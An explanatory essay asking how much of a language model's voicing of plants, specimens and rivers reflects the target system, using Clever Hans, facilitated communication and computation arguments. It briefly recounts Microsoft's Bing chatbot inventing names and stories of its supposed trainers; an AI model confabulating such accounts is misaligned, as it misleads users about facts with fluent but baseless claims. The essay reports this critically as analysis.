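# Whose intelligence is on display when a language model speaks for an animal, a cell or an AI agent

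## What happens when a language model speaks for another system?

Engineers, artists and scientists have begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to speak for things that have no language of their own: houseplants, rivers, museum specimens, animals, living cells and other computer programs. A person asks a question and gets an answer in ordinary sentences, often in the first person. The answers can be impressive, but it is unclear how much of the intelligence in them comes from the plant or the program and how much from the language model.

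The simplest case is a houseplant. Someone puts a moisture probe in the pot, and a language model receives the reading, say 11 percent, with an instruction to answer as the plant. When the owner asks how the plant is doing, the model replies, "I'm thirsty and worried about my roots."

Only the 11 percent reading came from the pot. The model supplied the grammar, the first person, and the knowledge, learned from human writing, that plants drink through their roots and that drought harms them. No sensor measured the worry. The model added it because speakers who are running out of water tend to worry in the stories and conversations people write. Even the number describes only the soil, since the probe would read the same in a pot of equally dry earth with no plant in it.

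Several groups have built talking plants. *Enhancing IoT based Plant Health Monitoring through Advanced Human Plant Interaction* (Agarwal, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone app that passes sensor readings to Google's Gemini model with a prompt like "Imagine you are a cactus". In one exchange, the generated reply is that the plant feels "hydrated and energized". The laboratory's sensors measured moisture, air temperature and humidity, which gave a basis for "hydrated" but not for "energized". Reed's *Little Shop of Conversations* describes a marketing agency's talking tomato plant. According to Reed, the agency gave the plant a personality before anyone spoke to it, and the replies make it seem as though one hears the plant's thoughts and feelings.

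### Why the model always has an answer

A language model is a neural network, a program that runs on billions of adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. Developers show it an enormous amount of text and adjust the numbers until it predicts well which fragment of a word comes next. Information about gardening helps predict the next word of a gardening manual, so the model picks up general knowledge as well as grammar. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

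To write a reply, the model takes all the text in front of it, computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each fragment comes from a distribution of the form

p(next fragment | instruction, reading, question, reply so far).

The probe's reading is one of several items to the right of the bar. If the probe comes loose and the reading is lost, the model still produces a sentence, because the instruction and the question still give it a distribution to draw from. It may produce "I have no reading today", but only if its training or its instruction has made that sentence likely, and an instruction to play a charming cactus makes it less likely. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) makes the general point that once a prompt has set a chatbot's purpose, the output takes whatever shape satisfies it.

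In February 2023, during a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the journalist Kevin Roose asked who had trained it. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) recounts that the chatbot named Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, and added a story about each. Alice, Bob and Carol are the stock characters of cryptography textbooks. A confabulation is a fluent, specific statement with no basis in the signal it supposedly reports, and readers can't detect it from the style alone. A language model speaking for a houseplant would describe the plant's roots just as fluently if the probe were lying on the windowsill.

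### The parts and the two directions

Whether a language model speaks for a cactus or a piece of software, the setup has the same few parts. The *target system* is the thing the model speaks for, such as a houseplant. The *channel* is the measurements or signals that pass between the target system and the model, which for the houseplant is one number every few minutes. The *translator* is the language model, with any trained parts attached to it. The *translator's prior* is what the translator would output from its training and prompt alone. The owner of a talking houseplant can find this prior by unplugging the probe and asking the usual questions.

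Many projects give the model written material along with live signals, which gives it more background to draw on but makes it harder to see what the signals contribute. The advertising agency Droga5 gave voices to trees in London, Dublin and Austin. According to Positive News' *Nature's voice?*, the model received bioelectrical signals and sensor data together with an account of each tree's lifespan and history. When a tree reminisces to a passer-by, the memories come from that written account, and the model could recount them even if the electrical signal failed.

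The person asking also affects the exchange, both by bringing assumptions into the prompt and by interpreting the answer. Roose asked the Bing chatbot several questions that presupposed emotions before it began to answer in emotional terms. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people assume a mind behind open-ended, responsive language, a mostly reliable shortcut because only humans produced such language for nearly all of history. Giving the system a plant's appearance does little to prevent this assumption. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a review of research on children, concludes that conversation alone may be enough to make a child treat an object as humanlike, whatever it looks like.

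A language model can translate for another system in two directions. It *reads out* the system when it turns readings into sentences, and it *steers* the system when it turns sentences into signals that act on it. Researchers are now building interfaces of this kind even for living cells. In *Plantbot*, Masumori, Maruyama and colleagues (2025) combine both directions in one machine, a living plant on a tracked robot base, which they exhibited in Tokyo. One language model converts soil measurements into short emotive statements such as "I am thirsty". A central model combines these with descriptions of the camera picture and with visitors' speech. A third decides whether to move, and a fourth writes the motor commands.

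The logs show what each part contributed. In one exchange, the soil model reported dry soil, the central model generated a request for water, and the movement model generated a plan to move to "absorb more moisture in this humidity". The plan came from the language model, and it was a poor one because driving a pot across a floor doesn't water its soil. In another exchange, which included no soil data, the camera model described two people standing in front of a building, and the robot set off towards them to talk more.

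### Dependence, accuracy and competence

When a language model speaks for a plant, people tend to treat three questions as one: whether the plant affects the words, whether the words are true, and whether the plant is intelligent.

*Dependence* means that the words change when the target system's state changes. The owner can check this by watering the plant and asking again. Published demonstrations do not always allow this check. Agarwal and colleagues tried their app on dry and moist soil, but the two replies they print are both cheerful about water, and they don't indicate which soil each came from, so a reader cannot tell whether the words depend on the moisture.

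*Accuracy* means that the words are true of the target system, which dependence does not guarantee. Many cacti do best in soil that stays dry for weeks in winter, so a translator that turns every low reading into "I'm thirsty" would match the probe but be wrong about the cactus all season. The worry about roots can also depend on the moisture, appearing when the reading falls and disappearing after watering, although there is no reason to think that the plant worries at all. Accuracy can also occur without dependence. A model whose prompt describes a fern in a heated flat in January will guess that the soil is dry, and it will often be right even with the probe unplugged.

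*Competence* means that the target system itself exercises the ability on display, so the ability remains even if someone removes the translator or makes it very simple. Suppose a plant's translator replies, "My soil is at 11 percent, so give me half a litre tonight", and this is exactly the right advice. The reply is true and depends on the state of the pot, but the plant didn't work out how much water to ask for or when.

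Without a formal measure of each part's contribution, the quickest way to see what the language model adds is to replace it with a crude translator. *Hello Houseplant*, a hobbyist's watering system, has no language model. It uses soil moisture and air readings to determine a "mood", which selects from a list of words and phrases that a small speaker plays. The owner still learns when conditions are bad, because the readings provide that information. The device lacks the conversation, botanical knowledge and expressions of worry that a language model would supply. A plant short of water also closes the pores in its leaves to reduce water loss. A soil probe does not measure this response, so the one relevant thing the plant is doing for itself never reaches the conversation.

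Masumori and colleagues would give the plant more credit. A plant needs water when its soil dries, whatever anyone thinks about it, and they argue that this need gives the whole machine a goal that no human imposed. They have a point, since a robot carrying a plastic fern would have no need for moist soil. But the probe transmits only dryness, and it would give the same reading in equally dry soil under a plastic fern. The language model turns "the soil is dry" into "I am thirsty" because it already associates plants with needing water. When the sentence about thirst is true, the living plant makes it true, but that doesn't show that the plant helped produce the sentence or decide what to do next.

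### Voices with no live signal

A language model can speak for a system without receiving any information from it. For *PlantWhisperer*, Christensen, Overgaard and colleagues (2026) built an app in which users add their plants by hand and then chat with them. Ten people tried it with a real basil plant on the table. Several said that the expressive tone strengthened their bond with their plants, and some spoke of a sense of responsibility. The basil sent nothing to the chatbot, so even if it had been dying, the replies would have stayed the same until somebody typed that in.

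Since October 2024, visitors to the University of Cambridge's Museum of Zoology have been able to scan a code beside any of 13 exhibits, most of them dead animals, and talk to the exhibit on their phones. The exhibits include a dodo skeleton, a preserved cockroach and a freeze-dried platypus. The company Nature Perspectives built the voices from information about each species and specimen, which the University of Cambridge says included how staff had prepared the specimen for display. In University of Cambridge Museums' *Exploring AI at the Museum of Zoology* (2025), the company's Abhik Palit explains that it also gives each exhibit memories, speech patterns and a "scientifically-informed personality", and that the museum could specify the personality it wanted.

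The dodo's present state cannot affect what its voice says, so the voice does not depend on the dodo in the sense defined above. It can still be accurate, because people who studied dodos wrote things down. The exhibit can also work well as an animated label, and 75.3 percent of the visitors who filled in the feedback form said they came away with a better understanding of how the species lived. But visitors' questions were most often about the animal's feelings and perspective, where the written record is least helpful. Nobody can check an answer like the one recorded in Making Science Public's *Chatting with a cockroach* (2024), in which the exhibit compared being a platypus to dancing to "nature's most eclectic symphony".

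A study in an Irish forest shows how much a short description can shape such a character's opinions. In *Synocene, Beyond the Anthropocene*, Hupont, Wainer and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a 27-item questionnaire on attitudes to nature 15 times. On items about emotion, such as finding consolation in nature, it often added that as an AI it had no personal feelings, and in two runs it left several unanswered. The team then wrote short descriptions of five characters, including a river, a slug and an oak "torn between his desire to cooperate and his distrust of Humans", and repeated the questionnaire for each. Scores for valuing nature for its own sake rose strongly in all five, although the team had not added any measurements of a river, a slug or an oak.

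Thirty-six local people then talked with the characters. The river character told one of them that it loved having people swim in it. Another participant complained that the answers about woodlands were generic and wrong about which species were native to Glengarriff, as one would expect from a translator relying on prior knowledge that included little about this particular forest.

Such performances can sensibly be understood as role-play. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this interpretation from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues. The model plays a river as an actor might, and its first-person or emotional wording does not establish that anyone is having the experience. Most gallery visitors probably half know this already. This distinction would matter more in legal processes and policy-making, where Nature Perspectives has said it hopes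 to represent nature.

In 2023 the British government's Policy Lab and Defra Futures, a team in the environment ministry, commissioned the design studio Superflux to imagine how officials might make decisions about fresh water in twenty years' time. Superflux's *The Ecological Intelligence Agency* (2023) describes the resulting AI, which speaks as the River Roding in east London. It drew on sources ranging from ecological data to residents' social media posts. The prompts cited the ballads of the English Romantic poets and the speech of London spoken-word artists, and included an instruction to lament, as the river, the spread of long-lasting industrial chemicals. More than 80 policymakers, academics, regulators and campaigners attended the forum that featured the AI.

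Dan McQuillan, a British critic of AI, objected to the whole idea. HOLO's *AI Critic Dan McQuillan Rebuts Proposed Ecological AI* (2023) quotes him, in a comment marked as edited, as saying, "Neither communities or rivers need AI 'to speak for them'". McQuillan called the project a sleight of hand that gestures at the non-human world while relying on large language models, and added that nobody can discuss sewage without mentioning privatization and debt. The sewage remark is the stronger criticism because Superflux chose the river's three subjects (chemicals, sewage and flooding), and a river voiced from a brief has no way to object to what the brief omits.

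Superflux calls the agency a "speculative proposal" and does not claim to have found out what the Roding thinks. The stated purpose is to make scientific evidence meaningful through poetry, so that those usually left out of decisions get a hearing. The AI is also designed to point to people who need consulting where its knowledge runs out. Jon Ardern, the studio's co-founder, told Puttkamer (2025), in *If A River Could Speak…*, that raw data on river pollution "don't lead to change", and conceded that the effect of such work is hard to quantify. Getting officials to care about a river is a defensible aim, but it gives no reason to treat the verses as testimony.

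Two years later, Superflux added sensor data in *Nobody Told Me Rivers Dream* (2025), which presents three sculptures for the banks of the Thames. Sensors record birdsong, water flow and weather, and models use the data to compose poetic prompts for passers-by. Ardern granted that critics rightly call much AI extractive, and asked whether it could serve "ecological intelligence" instead. The words can now depend on the river, but a given line might have been the same on a different tide. Giving the model data for the wrong tide and comparing the output would test this.

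## How was the question answered when the interpreter was a person?

Long before language models existed, psychologists gave human interpreters wrong information to see what answers came out. In 1904 they tested the people who questioned a horse in Berlin, and in the 1990s they tested helpers who steadied disabled people's hands at keyboards. Nearly all of these interpreters seem to have been sincere, but they were supplying the answers themselves.

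### Clever Hans

In 1904 a retired mathematics teacher named von Osten showed his horse, Hans, to visitors in a Berlin courtyard every day for free. He had taught Hans for four years with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters, rewarding him with bread and carrots. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times for the numerator, then ten for the denominator. He also spelled words using a numbered table of letters, gave dates and identified musical notes. Trickery seemed unlikely because Hans answered some strangers when his master was away. Thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew trainers' signals, examined the performance that September and found no tricks.

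The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer investigation, and his colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), the English edition of his 1907 book, describes trials in which an experimenter held up a number card that only Hans could see, and the questioner asked him to tap the number. They alternated these with trials in which the questioner knew the number, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or moody horse. When von Osten asked about a card with an 8, Hans tapped 14 times while von Osten did not know the number and 8 times once he knew it.

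| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number card | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a written word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

To test whether Hans could add, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. If Hans had been able to add, he would have done as well as usual.

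The pattern held even within single words. Pfungst asked Hans to spell "Arm", "Rom" and "Hans" when Pfungst himself knew the positions of only two letters, *a* and *s*, in von Osten's table. Hans got those two right and every other letter wrong. Pfungst then looked up the letters for three more words, and Hans tapped all 32 numbers without an error.

Hans sometimes answered correctly even when the questioner didn't know the answer. He gave the correct weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to know those four. Hans and the keeper both failed on more remote dates. Pfungst concluded that nobody present, including the questioner, should know the answer.

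He next investigated how the answer reached the horse. Wearing large blinders, Hans was right in 2 of 35 tests when he could not see the questioner, and in 89 percent of 56 tests when he could. In 39 of 108 earlier tests with smaller blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He answered 72 percent of those 39 correctly, and von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which wrongly suggested that Hans didn't need to see anyone.

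Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number von Osten expected, he relaxed and his head jerked upwards, which made Hans stop. Pfungst estimated the jerk at a fifth of a millimetre at most. He tested the explanation by making the movements deliberately. When he told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Leaning further forward made Hans tap faster. Questioners leaned further when they expected a large number, so Hans tapped large numbers faster, which his admirers had taken for a sign of intelligence.

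Pfungst himself gave the same signals before he knew they existed. In the laboratory he played the role of the horse, tapping with his hand while each of 25 people concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of involuntary head movement, and none of them worked out what he was watching for.

Hans could not count, read or tell the date, but he was remarkably good at detecting movement. He noticed movements that a circus manager had looked for and missed, and he did so reliably from up to three and a half metres away. Pfungst thought the horse perceived movement far better than the average person. Neither critics who dismissed the performance as a fraud nor admirers who believed Hans could do arithmetic would ever have discovered this ability.

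Von Osten and his supporters explained most of Hans's failures by saying that he could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer, lost respect for the questioner and played pranks. That theory is very hard to refute, since it predicts failure in exactly the tests that would expose it. Stumpf expected some people to object that the experiments had spoiled the horse. He pointed out that Hans was still solving decimal fractions for von Osten as brilliantly as before.

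Von Osten could have discovered the truth with an even simpler test, by asking the horse something it had never had a chance to learn. He taught in a strict order and never asked about anything he had not yet covered. Pfungst remarks that von Osten would have been surprised if he had asked for the value of Chinese coins or the logarithm of 1000. A correct answer would have been strong evidence that it came from the questioner.

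### Who was typing?

Facilitated communication began in Australia in the 1970s and 1980s. A helper supports the hand, wrist or arm of a disabled person who speaks little or not at all, while that person points to letters or types. Advocates believed that many such people could read and write but could not control their movements well enough to show it. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* (2022), which defends the method, explains that the helper was meant to steady the hand, restrain impulsive typing and give emotional support, then withdraw physical support as the typist improved.

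Whether the typist or the helper had written a message mattered a great deal, because the message could change lives. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (2021) recounts that a court let a girl with cerebral palsy leave an institution after she asked to do so through facilitated communication. In the United States, several typed messages contained allegations of sexual abuse.

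A message-passing test can settle this. In the basic version, which McGill University describes, the typist sees an object while the helper is out of the room. The helper then comes back, and the pair try to type the object's name. A stronger version gives the two people different information, such as showing the typist a picture of a key and the helper a picture of a cup. If the pair type "key", the word came from the typist, but if they type "cup", which the typist never saw, it came from the helper.

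Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz ran this test at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in New York State and published the results in 1993. The centre's own staff were using the method, and the team expected to show that it worked. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a post on a website critical of the method, gives the details. Twelve autistic people took part with nine helpers who firmly believed in it. Nine of the twelve reportedly typed full sentences on a regular basis. The researchers showed them pictures of everyday objects under three conditions:

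- Only the typist saw the picture, and the helper gave physical support.
- Only the typist saw the picture, and the helper could encourage but not touch.
- Both saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones, and the helper gave physical support.

Judges who did not know the method scored the responses from 180 trials and found none that was clearly correct for the typist's picture. Some responses were unintelligible, and others were correctly spelled words unrelated to the picture. According to the study's abstract, which SUNY Cortland reproduces, when the typist and helper saw different pictures, the only "correct" labels were for the helper's picture.

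Other teams got similar results. Szempruch and Jacobson, also in 1993, tested 23 people in their usual setting, with helpers of their own choice and no special apparatus. Behaviorist Book Club's *Evaluating facilitated communications of people with developmental disabilities* reports that nobody named the objects correctly when the helper had not seen them. In 2014, Schlosser and colleagues' *Facilitated communication and authorship* reviewed the published experiments and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues' *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* found no later experiments on authorship.

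### Why the helpers did not know

The helpers in the Wheeler study were devastated by the results. They did not feel that they had written anything, and later experiments suggest that most people in their position would have felt the same.

*Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (1998) describes an experiment in which 40 college students learned facilitated communication from a commercial training video and then supported a woman's hand. The researchers introduced her as disabled and unable to speak, but she was working with them. All 40 students produced typing and credited her with at least part of it, and most credited her with all of it. But 89 percent typed answers that matched information the researchers had given them, most of which the woman did not know. Telling students about the controversy over the method did not change this.

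The title refers to the ideomotor effect, in which thinking of a movement produces a slight movement that the person doesn't notice making. Von Osten's head jerked for much the same reason, and the effect also makes a hand-held pendulum swing in the direction its holder has in mind. Students who responded more strongly to a pendulum also responded more as helpers. A helper who expects the next letter to be *t* may nudge the typist's hand towards it, feel the hand move and conclude that the typist moved it.

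People find it difficult to keep their own knowledge out of their answers, even when they try. In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow asked participants to answer yes-or-no questions at random. Participants got more of the easy questions right than the hard ones, and neither extra opportunity nor an incentive removed the effect. When participants tried to answer on behalf of another person in further experiments, their own knowledge again influenced the answers, but they gave the other person credit.

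Everyday experience would not have corrected the helpers' mistake. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, note that every uncontrolled study had supported the method. Supporters cited unusual phrases, distinctive spelling mistakes and facts that the helper supposedly did not know as evidence. But a helper can also produce odd phrases and misspellings, and may have forgotten where they learned a fact.

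### How well do the defenders' replies hold up?

Defenders replied that autistic people often have trouble finding words, especially under pressure, and that formal tests are confrontational. The Wheeler team had tried to address this reasonable worry. The typists got used to the room in advance and worked in short sessions, with breaks and encouragement. After hearing that the study would prove the words were their own, they had also agreed to take part, in messages typed with their helpers. They kept typing during the sessions, and some pairs typed spontaneous messages between tasks.

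Anxiety cannot explain how a typist could name a picture that only the helper had seen, though it could explain a blank or a garbled word. Saloviita and colleagues also tested 11 pairs in familiar surroundings with staff they knew. *Controlled Studies*, a list on the same critical website, reports that they could not validate the typing of any of the 11.

Hussman Foundation's *Does Science Support Support* makes the more practical objection that researchers typically tested people in a single session. It cites a 1996 study by Cardinal and colleagues, which ran many more trials over a longer period and got more favourable results. The objection is worth considering, because practice at an unfamiliar task might well help some people. But the 2014 review, published eighteen years after that study, still firmly reached the opposite conclusion. The foundation also complains that people in the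 Wheeler study often pointed without looking at the letters. If so, it is hard to see how they could have been choosing the letters.

More recent work in support of such methods has mostly measured what the disabled person does. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) found traces of both people's style in the typed texts, but acknowledges that its methods cannot determine whose content the texts express. *Critiques of Pro FC Articles* describes a 2020 eye-tracking study of nine autistic people who pointed to letters on a board that an assistant held up. The participants looked at most letters about half a second before pointing to them. This suggests they were taking an active part, but a person following someone else's cues might also look before pointing. Message passing could distinguish between the two explanations, but according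 to *Critiques of Facilitated Communication (FC/S2C/RPM)*, practitioners of the newer letterboard methods have resisted rigorous tests of authorship.

The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the professional body for speech therapists in the United States, calls facilitated communication discredited and says that nobody should use it. ASHA's *Facilitated Communication* (2018) warns that it can delay access to methods that work. The statement explicitly excludes people who type without a helper's influence. They can still communicate when the interpreter is gone, which is what competence requires. The failed tests show who wrote particular messages, but they don't show that the disabled people had nothing to say.

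### Applying the test to a language model

Both investigations relied on giving the interpreter and the system different information and checking whose information the answer matched. That party had produced the answer. In von Osten's courtyard and in ordinary typing sessions, both parties usually had the same information, so a correct answer could have come from either of them, and years of correct answers did not show which.

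In one especially direct experiment, Stumpf and Pfungst stood beside Hans together, each thinking of a different number. When Stumpf thought of 5 and Pfungst of 8, Hans tapped 8. When Stumpf thought of 7 and Pfungst of 4, he tapped 4. In all ten such tests, Hans tapped Pfungst's number, because by then he responded more to Pfungst's movements than to Stumpf's.

A language model is a much easier interpreter to test than a person. A helper who has seen a picture can't be made to forget it, and von Osten eventually withdrew his horse from the experiments. The owner of a houseplant that talks through a language model can ask the same question a thousand times, clearing the conversation each time. The owner can give the model the real moisture reading in some runs, no reading in others, and a different pot's reading in the rest, to see whether the replies change with the reading.

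Hans's accuracy fell to about chance when his questioner had not seen the card. The same test is harder to apply to a language model, which already knows enough to often guess right without a reading, as with the fern in the heated flat. Hiding the reading might therefore barely lower its score. Stray details in a prompt can also give an answer away, as the keeper's knowledge of the calendar did. A fair test needs facts that the model could neither guess nor pick up elsewhere, so some researchers now plant such facts in the target system.

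## Can the translation do all the work by itself?

Von Osten supplied his horse's answers without knowing it. Two American philosophers, Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1990, argued that an interpreter with enough freedom can find any computation in any object, even a rock or a wall. They were arguing against the theory that a mind is a program running on a brain. If every object runs every program, running the right program can't be what gives something a mind. The argument also bears on language models, which can interpret a signal with plenty of freedom.

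### The rock and the wall

Putnam published his proof in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. It concerns finite-state automata, which describe a machine as a list of states and a rule for which state comes next. His example has two states, A and B, and alternates between them, so in seven minutes it goes through ABABABA. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out how Putnam finds this machine in an ordinary object, such as a rock, between 12:00 and 12:07:

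1. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
2. Divide the seven minutes into one-minute intervals, and call the conditions that the rock passes through in each interval s1, s2 and so on up to s7. No condition repeats, so these groups don't overlap.
3. Define *a* as "in s1, s3, s5 or s7" and *b* as "in s2, s4 or s6".
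4. Translate *a* as A and *b* as B.

Under this translation, the rock goes through ABABABA, the same sequence the machine should follow. A different machine needs only a different grouping in step 3. Any program running without outside input goes through a sequence of states, so some grouping fits it too.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim in less detail. He told a meeting of the American Philosophical Association that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern among its moving molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall runs every program, including any that the brain runs.

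The interpreter who groups the rock's conditions has to know the sequence ABABABA beforehand. If the machine were working out something nobody knew, such as the best move in a chess position, the interpreter would have to find the move first and then assign it to the rock. Petroncini, in a note on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with a computer chip. Engineers decide which voltages count as 0 and 1 before any program runs, and keep that choice whatever the program does.

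### What the rock would have done otherwise

Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only a single run of the machine. The rule "A leads to B" applies whenever the machine is in state A, including in situations that never arise. The rock went from *a* to *b* at 12:01, but a warm draught could have sent it into a condition with no label. If the machine also has a rule that C leads to D, but was never in state C during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule.

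Chalmers then answered his own objection by proving that any object with a clock and a dial runs every automaton that takes no input. A clock here is a part that steps reliably through a sequence, and a dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Most objects probably contain both, since even a mark on a rock can serve as a dial. He concluded that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, because each state can lead to only one other.

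A chess program is different because its next state depends on the opponent's move. The rock goes through the same conditions whatever anyone plays, so it does not count as running the program. But correct responses to every input still don't show what is happening inside a system. Chalmers imagines one machine that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it technically counts as running the second machine's program, although it never tests whether a number is prime.

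Chalmers therefore also required the system to have separate physical parts corresponding to the parts of the program, each changing in response to the others as the program specifies. A fake can still meet this requirement if every part stores the entire previous state, but a fake with three parts then triples in size at every step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. No real rock or wall comes close to having such a structure. Chalmers admits that his definition wrongly includes such fakes, and he leaves fixing it as an open problem.

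Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, still defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a program. This may matter to someone who thinks a single run could be enough for consciousness. It doesn't help show competence, because a film of a chess game also goes through the right moves but can't respond to a different move.

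Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. His deeper objection was that a voltage is a symbol only because people assign it that role, not because of anything in its physics. Even if he is right, people can assign symbols before or after they know the answer, and anyone can check which they did.

### Playing chess with a waterfall

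In 2011 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how anyone would use a waterfall to choose chess moves. The player would need one procedure to turn the position on the board into a starting state of the water, and another to turn the water's final state into a good move. If states can be labelled as freely as Putnam allowed, some such pair of procedures exists. But falling water has no connection with chess, so the procedures would almost certainly have to compute the good move themselves. Aaronson conjectured that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that uses similar time and memory and doesn't consult it, which would mean that the waterfall contributes nothing.

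Computer scientists had already met this difficulty when comparing problems. They translate one problem into another and see whether a solution to the second yields a solution to the first. When they looked for the hardest of the problems that computers can solve efficiently, they found that a translator with the same computing power could solve the first problem without using the second, so every problem counted as the hardest. They fixed this by restricting the translator, commonly by giving it too little working memory to store the question.

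The same restriction gives a test for any system that a language model speaks for:

contribution of the system = best score of a limited translator with the system − best score of the same limited translator without it

If the difference is zero, the translator did not need the system. If a translator that cannot play chess plays well when connected to a box, the box is contributing to its play.

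The test is hard to apply. Nobody can try every possible translator, which is why Aaronson offers a conjecture about the waterfall rather than a proof. A strong translator can also hide a real ability. If a chess computer's moves pass through a language model that already plays better chess, the computer adds nothing to the score, although it plays perfectly well alone. A weaker translator avoids this problem, but one too weak to read chess notation would get nothing from the computer either. A higher score also does not by itself show intelligence, because a thermometer lets a translator answer new questions too, and nobody would call the thermometer intelligent.

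### Factoring with a penny

Physicists have produced a real case in which the translation did everything. Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. It is easy for 15 but very hard for numbers with hundreds of digits, and some widely used encryption relies on that difficulty. Shor's algorithm would let a large quantum computer factor such numbers quickly. To factor a number N, the algorithm picks another number, the base, and uses the remainders from dividing the base's successive powers by N. These remainders repeat in a cycle, and the quantum computer finds the cycle's length. An ordinary computer can then easily calculate the factors.

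With N = 15 and a base of 11, the remainders repeat after two steps, because 11² = 121 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. The factors are then 5, the largest number that divides both 15 and 11 − 1, and 3, the largest number that divides both 15 and 11 + 1.

In *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* (2013), Smolin, Smith and Vargo showed that every product of two different odd primes has a base whose powers repeat every two steps. With such a base, the quantum part of the calculation is so small that a fair coin can replace it. They tossed a penny 20 times to "factor" RSA-768, a 232-digit number. But their formula for the base uses the two prime factors, so they needed the answer before they could set up the experiment.

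The paper is a joke with a serious purpose. Smolin and colleagues argued that all the factoring experiments up to then had benefited from this trick to some degree, and that a set-up procedure must not "know the answer to the problem being solved". The practice continued. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, matched the quantum records with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog. *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes their complaint that experimenters use an ordinary computer to turn the number into a different problem that a physics experiment can solve.

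The test of contribution shows that the penny adds nothing. Anyone who has the special base can calculate the factors of RSA-768 from it without tossing the penny, and tossing the penny without the base doesn't help to find them.

### How many bits come from the pot?

Information theory offers a way to put a number on a system's contribution. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss and two bits is the uncertainty about four equally likely outcomes. Let S be the system's state, T the text, and C everything the translator already knows from its training and prompt. The *conditional mutual information* is

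I(T;S|C) = H(S|C) − H(S|C,T)

Here H(S|C) is the uncertainty about the system's state for someone who knows only C, and H(S|C,T) is the uncertainty that remains after that person reads the text, T. The difference is how much the text reveals about the system beyond what the translator could have said anyway.

Take a houseplant whose moisture sensor has four equally likely readings: dry, moist, wet and waterlogged. The uncertainty before reading is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the text can't remove more uncertainty than there was. The reply may run to a thousand words, but at most 2 bits of it come from the pot. The figure is often lower:

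| What happens | Uncertainty before reading | Uncertainty after reading | Bits from the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text always makes the level clear | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The text shows only whether the soil is dry | 2 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| Someone has unplugged the sensor | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The text makes the level clear, but the prompt already made "dry" 85 percent likely and the other levels 5 percent each | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

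In the last row the prompt leaves the reading less to add.

Most of the variation in a long reply comes from the model's random choices rather than the soil. Suppose the reply has 300 word fragments and the random choice of each adds half a bit on average. The text then varies by about 150 bits between runs, and at most 2 of those bits can reflect the soil. Neither figure includes the botanical knowledge in the reply, because that belongs to C.

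This measures dependence, not accuracy. A translator that swapped "dry" and "waterlogged" every time would still score 2 bits, since a reader who knew about the swap could undo it. C is never complete in practice, because nobody can list all the information in a language model. The owner can get round this by drawing lots to decide how much to water the pot. Nothing in the model's training or prompt can then predict the moisture level, so any match between text and soil has to come through the sensor.

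### The box that adds zero bits

Conditional mutual information gives the wrong result when a system's contribution is a calculation. Suppose a user enters 8,051 into a box that factors numbers, and the box displays 83 and 97. The number is part of C and has only one pair of prime factors, so C already determines the answer. H(S|C) is therefore zero, and the box adds zero bits.

A patient person could factor 8,051 with a pencil. But the box would also score zero if it factored a 617-digit number, which no published method can do on existing computers. (This may not be true of unpublished methods. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that British officials have confirmed a new discovery affecting encryption now in use, but would not name the algorithms.) The formula treats a number and its factors as the same information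 because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power.

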